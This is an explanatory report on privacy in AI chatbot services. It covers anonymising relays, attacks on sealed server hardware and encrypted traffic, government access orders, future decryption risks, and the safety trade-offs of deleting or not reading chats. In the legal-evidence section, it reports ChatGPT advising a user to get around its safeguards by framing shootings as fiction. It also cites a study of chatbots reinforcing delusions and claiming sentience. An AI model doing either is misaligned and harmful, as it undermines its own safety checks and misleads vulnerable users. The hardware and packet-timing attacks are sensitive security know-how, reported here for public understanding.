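Providers can also make it harder for someone who reads a chat to tell whose it is. Apple and Meta both send requests through a relay run by another company. Meta uses Fastly, an American internet firm, which sees the user's IP address but can't read the request. Meta receives the request without the address.

The service still has to keep out strangers and limit how much each person uses it. Apple does this with single-use tickets based on *blind signatures*. The phone creates a random ticket, disguises it mathematically and asks Apple to sign it. It then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a ticket Apple has never seen. When the phone uses the ticket, Apple can recognise its signature but can't tell which customer it signed for.

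The anonymity Meta offers users has gaps. Some features use the relay only to help choose a server, then send the rest of the conversation directly over Meta's network, where Meta may see the user's IP address. ChatAI's *WhatsApp's New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026) reports that WhatsApp can also see that a user has opened Incognito Chat. But unlike having ByLock, opening a feature in one of the world's most popular apps proves almost nothing about a person.

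A government could order the relay and the provider to cooperate. Fastly, Cloudflare and Meta are all American companies. If Fastly recorded when each address sent data and Meta recorded when each request arrived, someone could use the times to match many of the requests to addresses.

Anonymous access also works without sealed hardware. Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, forwards prompts to ordinary chatbot providers without passing on the user's IP address. The provider can read the prompt but doesn't get an account name with it. This helps someone who asks a single question about a drug, but it helps much less in a long conversation full of identifying details.

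### Attacks on the sealed hardware

In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing under $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The processor encrypted the same data identically each time it was written to the same memory address, so the researchers could spot repeats and work out secret keys. On Intel servers they recovered the keys used for attestation reports, which let them pass off an unprotected machine as a sealed one. They could also fool users of Nvidia's confidential graphics processors. AMD's chips had the same weakness in their memory encryption.

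A few weeks earlier, a team from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham had announced Battering RAM, an attack that uses a $50 device against Intel and AMD servers with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD replied that they don't design these protections to withstand someone who can open the machine.

Some attacks need no physical access. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, published StackWarp, an attack that let whoever controls the rest of a machine interfere with programs in the sealed part of an AMD processor. AMD issued a fix. Meta acknowledges in its paper that researchers keep finding ways around sealed hardware and that it can't rule out others.

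Meta's servers use AMD processors and Apple's machines at Google use Intel ones, both alongside Nvidia graphics processors. The graphics processors Meta describes don't encrypt their own memory or the links between them. Meta relies partly on how fast the data moves and on nobody selling a device to intercept it, which is a weak defence against a state that can build one. Apple's machines at Google use a newer Nvidia design that supports encryption on the links between graphics processors.

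These attacks are unlikely at most companies, because an intruder would have to get past the guards and tamper with a running server. A regime that took over the provider would control the guards. Meta lists memory encryption and secure buildings among its protections against physical attack, but TEE.fail worked on encrypted memory, and the regime would also control the building.

The attacker would still gain much less than by seizing an ordinary chat database. Sealed servers keep no old chats, so the attacker couldn't read anything from before the attack. Apple keeps a public ledger of the machines at Google that belong to its system, and Meta logs the identities of its chips. The attacker therefore couldn't buy a server, extract its keys and impersonate Apple or Meta, but would need to break into a listed machine.

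Attackers would also have trouble targeting a particular person, because neither system lets anyone steer that person's requests to a particular server. Suppose the attackers have compromised enough machines to read one chat in a thousand. If a journalist starts a new chat every day, they have only about a 3 per cent chance of seeing any of her chats in the next month. But if they are looking for anyone who opposes the government, and 100 million people each start one chat a day, they can search 100,000 chats a day. They wouldn't have account names, but some people would give their names in the chats.

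### What the size of the packets reveals

Encryption hides the words but not how much data is moving or when. Most chatbots send an answer piece by piece as the model generates it, so someone watching the connection sees a distinctive pattern of packet sizes and timing.

In November 2025 researchers at Microsoft published Whisper Leak, a test of this method on 28 language models. They trained software to distinguish conversations about whether money laundering is legal from unrelated ones, using only the size and timing of the encrypted packets. They then estimated how well it would do if only one conversation in about 10,000 was on that topic. For many of the models, it found between 5 and 20 per cent of those conversations without flagging any unrelated ones.

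That absence of false alarms would be valuable to a persecutor. As the earlier example showed, if a text classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of users, they would outnumber the real targets. This method missed most targets but produced a short and accurate list. The eavesdropper could be the user's internet company, which knows the subscriber's name and address, so neither the AI company nor a court would need to be involved. The test covered one topic at a time under controlled conditions, and real traffic is messier.

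OpenAI, Microsoft and some other providers responded by adding random amounts of filler to their answers, which makes the attack much less accurate. Providers could also send answers in larger batches, though users would wait longer for the first words. Sealing the server does not prevent the attack by itself, because the encrypted answer still has to travel to the user.

### Britain's order to Apple

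A government can order a company to undo its encryption. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to do this under the Investigatory Powers Act, which also made internet companies store records of the websites people visit. The Washington Post revealed the order the following month.

The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts phone backups, photos and notes in Apple's cloud service with keys stored only on the user's devices. Without the setting, Apple holds the keys to most of this material and can give the material to police who have a warrant. Britain wanted Apple to be able to provide the encrypted material too, and according to the Post, the order covered users worldwide. The law forbids companies from disclosing that they have received such an order.

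On 21 February 2025, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain rather than build a way in. It said existing users there would eventually have to turn the setting off. Apple couldn't do that for them, because it didn't have their keys. So the encryption still protected data already in the cloud, but the government's demand left British users to choose between giving up the protection and giving up the service.

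Apple also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the existence of the case secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a new order in September, this time limited to British users' data. Apple said it still couldn't offer the setting in Britain.

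The British government had a serious reason for wanting access. Police use cloud backups to investigate terrorism and child abuse, and a court can authorise a search of almost anything else a suspect owns. Ministers were not looking for dissidents, but a later government could use the same power to look for them, and the secrecy rule would make it hard for users to learn that they had lost their protection.

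A government could order the company behind a sealed chatbot to close the service, which users would notice. It could also order the company to make the app copy text before encrypting it, since the same company makes the app that performs all the checks. Or it could demand altered server software. The company would have to enter the altered version in the public log, or users' phones would refuse to connect. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a new version for inspection, and Meta may hold some versions back for about as long while other companies fix security flaws. Someone who writes 10 messages a day could send 900 before outsiders could inspect the software.

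This is one reason to prefer a system whose software anyone can inspect on the day of release. It is also much better than an ordinary provider with no retention limit, from which the same government could get five years of messages within hours.

### Copying now and decrypting later

Somebody who can't read an encrypted message today can copy it and try to decrypt it later. During the Second World War, American codebreakers began to study stored Soviet telegrams that they couldn't read, and they continued until 1980. In 1949, a telegram from 1944 helped them identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given the Soviet Union atomic bomb secrets.

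Agencies still keep messages they can't read. Rules the National Security Agency adopted in 2009, which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, let it store encrypted communications for as long as they might be useful for codebreaking. If an agency has recorded a chat on its way to the provider, the provider's 30-day limit doesn't apply to that copy.

Sometimes an agency needs only a key to read encrypted traffic. In 2013 an American court ordered Lavabit, Snowden's email provider, to surrender the private key that protected all its users' connections. Its founder handed over the key and closed the company. Modern connections use a new key each time and then discard it, so an agency that has recorded the traffic can't decrypt it with the server's long-term key and has to break the encryption itself.

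A device and a server first agree on a shared secret using *public-key cryptography*, usually a method based on elliptic curves, or RSA in older systems. They then use that secret to encrypt the text with a faster cipher, such as AES. Anyone who recorded the exchange and can break the public-key step can recover the secret and read the text. A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve methods, although nobody appears to have built one.

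AI may now have found another way around encryption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in cryptographic methods now used on the internet. The flaws "have always existed". Nine days earlier, Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, had reported Marlinspike's view that nobody knew whether AI could break encryption.

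OpenAI and Anthropic say their cryptography findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't judge how close anyone is to reading real messages. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is imminent.

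"No immediate threat" only partly reassures people worried about persecution. A government that copied their traffic in 2020 can wait until 2040 to try to decrypt it, and a flaw that has always existed affects old copies as much as new ones. The companies have restricted access to their findings, but they also warn that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research.

The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematical problems. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. According to Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they don't share the newly found weaknesses. In the statement, eight companies, including Apple, Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft but not Meta, backed a faster move to the standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migrations to take several years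 and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

New cryptographic methods can fail too. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum encryption, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July an AI model significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for digital signatures, and improved an attack on a simplified version of AES. Neither result affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because engineers are still choosing the replacements. Many systems now combine an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both.

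If public-key cryptography were broken, chats that a user's device had encrypted with a long AES key should stay secret, as long as the device hadn't sent that key anywhere under public-key encryption. Sealed servers are more exposed because they rely on digital signatures to prove what they are, and Meta's still create elliptic-curve keys for this purpose. An attacker who could forge AMD's signatures could impersonate a sealed server and read new chats, though forged signatures alone wouldn't decrypt old recordings.

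Moving to the new standards protects only what people send afterwards, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy already in an intelligence agency's archive. But mass recording costs money, and an agency has a copy only if it was collecting at the right place and time. A user's chats from 2024 are therefore still much more likely to reach a future government from the provider's disks than from recorded traffic.

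## What is lost when a company keeps less or cannot read the chats?

A provider that deletes chats quickly, or can't read them, loses some of its ability to protect people. It may miss a user who is planning a murder, and it may have nothing to show a family that wants to know what a chatbot told their son before he died.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says the company reads chats because a single message may look harmless when a pattern over several conversations does not. Software screens what users write, and trained staff read the chats it flags, together with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI tells the police. The need to look for patterns is also a reason to keep chats for some time, because staff can't check deleted messages.

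### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that software had detected the account, and that the staff who reviewed it did not tell the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). About a dozen employees looked at the chats and some wanted to call the Canadian police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

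O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date. OpenAI would report the same account today. Sam Altman later apologised to the town.

The case supports reading chats more than it supports storing them for years. OpenAI had the chats it needed in June 2025, and its staff read them and decided not to call the police, a decision the company would now make differently. Deleting unflagged chats after 30 days would not have affected that decision. A company can recognise a banned user who returns by a phone number or payment card, without an archive of conversations. But if OpenAI had been unable to read the chats, its staff could not have considered calling the police. It is impossible to know whether a call seven months before the attack would have prevented it.

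Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI in California for negligence. In September, the company asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that Canadian courts should hear them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

OpenAI also tried to keep the chats secret. On 3 December a federal judge refused and ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, though Pfefferkorn argues that it does. The ruling was about court secrecy, not a police demand. But if other courts decide that the Act doesn't cover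 chatbots, police would no longer need a warrant under it, and users would have to rely on the Constitution and company policy.

### Other threats

In March 2026 a man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and described waiting for her in the car park of a sports centre. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police arrested him. His lawyer said he owned no guns. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to 박 (2026) in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. Anthropic has made such reports too. In October a woman in Florida faced a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas, as Wilkins (2026) describes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*.

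A 37-year-old man asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI alerted the French authorities, and an armed police unit arrested him in Strasbourg on 3 April 2026. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and the authorities committed him to hospital against his will, according to Particle.news' *FBI Flag of ChatGPT Threat Leads to RAID Arrest in Strasbourg*. Supporters of referrals could argue that the alert got a sick man treatment, though critics could object to sending armed police to arrest someone who needed a doctor.

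Sometimes a provider may see nothing to report, because journalists and criminology students ask questions similar to an attacker's. According to OECD's *ChatGPT Used to Plan and Execute Florida State University Shooting* (2026), before a shooting killed two people at the university in April 2025, the gunman had asked ChatGPT about weapons and about how many victims it takes to attract media attention. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

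### Child abuse, fraud and covert operations

Police referrals are rare compared with child-safety reports. OpenAI made 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The number of people reported is probably lower, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image and counts follow-up reports separately.

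American law doesn't require providers to look for child sexual abuse material, and a provider that can't see what users upload has nothing to report. One common detection method compares the digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with those of known abuse images. It runs at upload and doesn't need stored chats, but it misses images that nobody has catalogued.

Fraud takes longer to recognise, because a romance scammer's request to polish a love letter looks like anyone else's. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned the accounts of scammers who posed as dating agencies, law firms and American officials (Reuters, *From dating scams to fake lawyers*, 2026).

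OpenAI also banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI concluded from these requests that Chinese law enforcement was running a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. Reading these chats exposed people who were persecuting others. Outsiders would not have had this evidence if the user had run a model on his own computer or if OpenAI had been unable to read his requests.

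### Evidence and research

Old records can help convict persecutors. Seltzer and Anderson, who documented many abuses of population data, also point out that such data have been important evidence in prosecuting human rights abuses.

Population records were used as evidence in the trial of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general. The demographer Helge Brunborg compared lists of people missing from Srebrenica with the 1991 Yugoslav census, to confirm that they had existed, and with later voter lists, to check that they had not turned up alive. He counted at least 7,475 missing or dead. The court convicted Krstić of genocide in 2001, and an appeal court later changed the conviction to aiding and abetting genocide. The same census had also recorded people's ethnicity, the kind of information that makes a register dangerous.

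Chat logs can also be evidence against the provider. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits accusing OpenAI of causing dependency, delusions and suicides, and such cases depend heavily on what the chatbot wrote. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, the judge said "a central issue" was how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction.

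A company that fears lawsuits may therefore prefer short retention for reasons unrelated to privacy. If OpenAI had deleted unflagged chats after 30 days, the families might have had only the chats flagged in June and the last month of the second account. Encrypting the history with the user's own key would partly solve this, because an injured user could still produce the chats. A dead user's family could produce them only by getting into the user's device.

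Researchers need logs to find out how chatbots behave over long periods, which short laboratory tests can miss. One team studied nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them. About 15.5 per cent of the users' messages contained delusions, and the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in about 21 per cent of their replies, according to Particle.news' *Stanford Study Maps How Chatbots Reinforce Delusions and Risky Behavior*. The study did not show that chatbots cause psychosis. Providers don't have to keep everyone's chats for research like this, since volunteers can donate their own histories, as they did for Zaman and Garimella. But volunteers differ from other users, and they can't include people who have died.

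Deleting chats and making them unreadable have different costs.

| Purpose | What 30-day deletion loses | What an unreadable system loses |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a threat | Warning signs spread over more than a month | Review by staff and most police referrals |
| Reporting child abuse images | Little | Reports, unless an automatic check sends the image out |
| Finding scams and covert operations | Patterns that take more than a month to appear | Everything except account details and timing |
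| Evidence in court | Older chats, unless the user saved them | Everything except the user's own copy |
| Research | Changes over many months | Everything except what users donate |

A company that keeps chats only briefly loses fairly little of its ability to respond to emergencies, which depends mostly on recent messages. It loses more if it can't read the chats. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* acknowledges that a provider that can't see a conversation can't step in to prevent harm.

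### How accurate are the referrals?

OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It gave no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Nobody outside the company can tell how many of those people were dangerous, how many were writing fiction and how many were ill. News coverage doesn't show the proportions, because the press is more likely to report an arrest than a police visit that finds no threat. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). The reports would be far more useful if they included what the police found.

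A small change of threshold could greatly increase the number of referrals. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (Vaswani, *OpenAI Data Shows 560,000 ChatGPT Users Flag Signs of Psychosis Every Week*). Most people with these conditions are no danger to anyone. If OpenAI referred one in a hundred of them each week, it would make about 73,000 referrals a quarter.

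A mistaken referral can do serious harm. OpenAI has said that unannounced police visits could distress young people. Futurism suggests that someone could impersonate an enemy and type threats into ChatGPT so that police raid the enemy's home.

### A duty to report

After Tumbler Ridge, many Canadians wanted the law to decide when a company must call the police. Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* argues that banks must report suspected money laundering and health professionals must report patients who seem seriously dangerous, so AI companies should not be allowed to set their own reporting threshold and face no consequences when they get it wrong.

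A public rule is easier to challenge than a private one, but the example of banks suggests that a duty to report can lead to too many reports. Banks face penalties for reporting too little and hardly any for reporting too much, and American financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year. Also, unlike a doctor, who knows the patient, a provider's reviewer is reading a stranger's text.

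Canada's government introduced a more cautious bill in June 2026. House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require chatbot companies to have measures for intervening in a crisis, but not to search proactively for harmful content. Companies would have to describe how they escalate serious risks to the police and disclose how often they do it, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. They would not have to report particular incidents, according to Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. Parliament was still considering it in October.

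GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* reports that the bill would also create a commission that could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police. Such guidance would be easier to change than a statute. An opinion article in the Epoch Times predicts that unclear duties and large fines will push companies to do more than the law requires.

For someone worried about political change, the main objection is that a reporting system is easy to redirect. A provider that reports violent threats already has software that scans every message, staff who judge the results and a contact in the police. A later government would only have to add a category, such as support for a banned party, and the provider could start reporting new chats within days, even if it had deleted the old ones.

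Systems for reporting crimes don't always expand to cover political offences. American companies have sent child abuse reports to the national clearing house since 1998, and Congress has since added other crimes against children but not political offences. But American courts could strike down a duty to report dissent, so this record is weak evidence of what a government without such courts would do.

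### Middle courses

Several arrangements let a company keep part of the benefit of storing and reading chats without storing and reading everything, but the company gives something up with each.

Software can check each message as the user sends it, and the chatbot can refuse, end the conversation or suggest a helpline. OpenAI announced in October that it was working on ending chats in which a user fixates on violence. A sealed server could run the same kind of check and then delete the text. The provider would then be unable to detect patterns that develop slowly or to investigate afterwards, and a user whom the software misjudged would have no record to support an appeal.

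The software can also alert someone other than the police. OpenAI's parental controls let it notify parents when reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager's chats, without showing them the chats. Notifying parents avoids an armed response to an illness, but it could endanger a teenager whose parents are causing the distress.

A provider can delete ordinary chats quickly and keep those its software flags as suspicious for longer, so that staff can review them and courts can obtain them. It then loses the harmful chats that the software fails to recognise, including those involving new kinds of fraud. A later government would also inherit a small, convenient collection of the chats that looked most suspicious, so the flags should cover only narrow categories such as threats to life.

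A provider can keep only aggregate statistics. It counts the chats that involve suicidal thoughts, for example, publishes the total and deletes the chats. OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 people is this kind of statistic. It can show that a problem is large or growing, but nobody can use it to help any of those people or prove what happened to one of them. Researchers also can't use the deleted chats to answer new questions.

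Small counts can be dangerous too, as the block-by-block counts of Japanese Americans were. A provider can refuse to publish figures for small areas, or use *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to each count so that nobody can tell whether it includes a particular person. Noise of about ten people hardly affects a count of 560,000 but, as intended, makes a count of 12 nearly useless.

A program on the user's device can check text or images before encrypting them. In August 2021 Apple proposed that iPhones compare photos with fingerprints of known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud. Apple could have reviewed the matches only after an account had about 30. Security researchers objected that a government could demand that Apple add other images to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

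Checking a conversation is harder than matching a known image, because the phone would need a model that can tell a real threat from fiction, and small models make more mistakes. If the program only showed the user a warning or a helpline number, it would create no record for anyone to seize, but a determined attacker could ignore it. If it reported the user to the company or the police, it would work much like the Jingwang app in Ürümqi.
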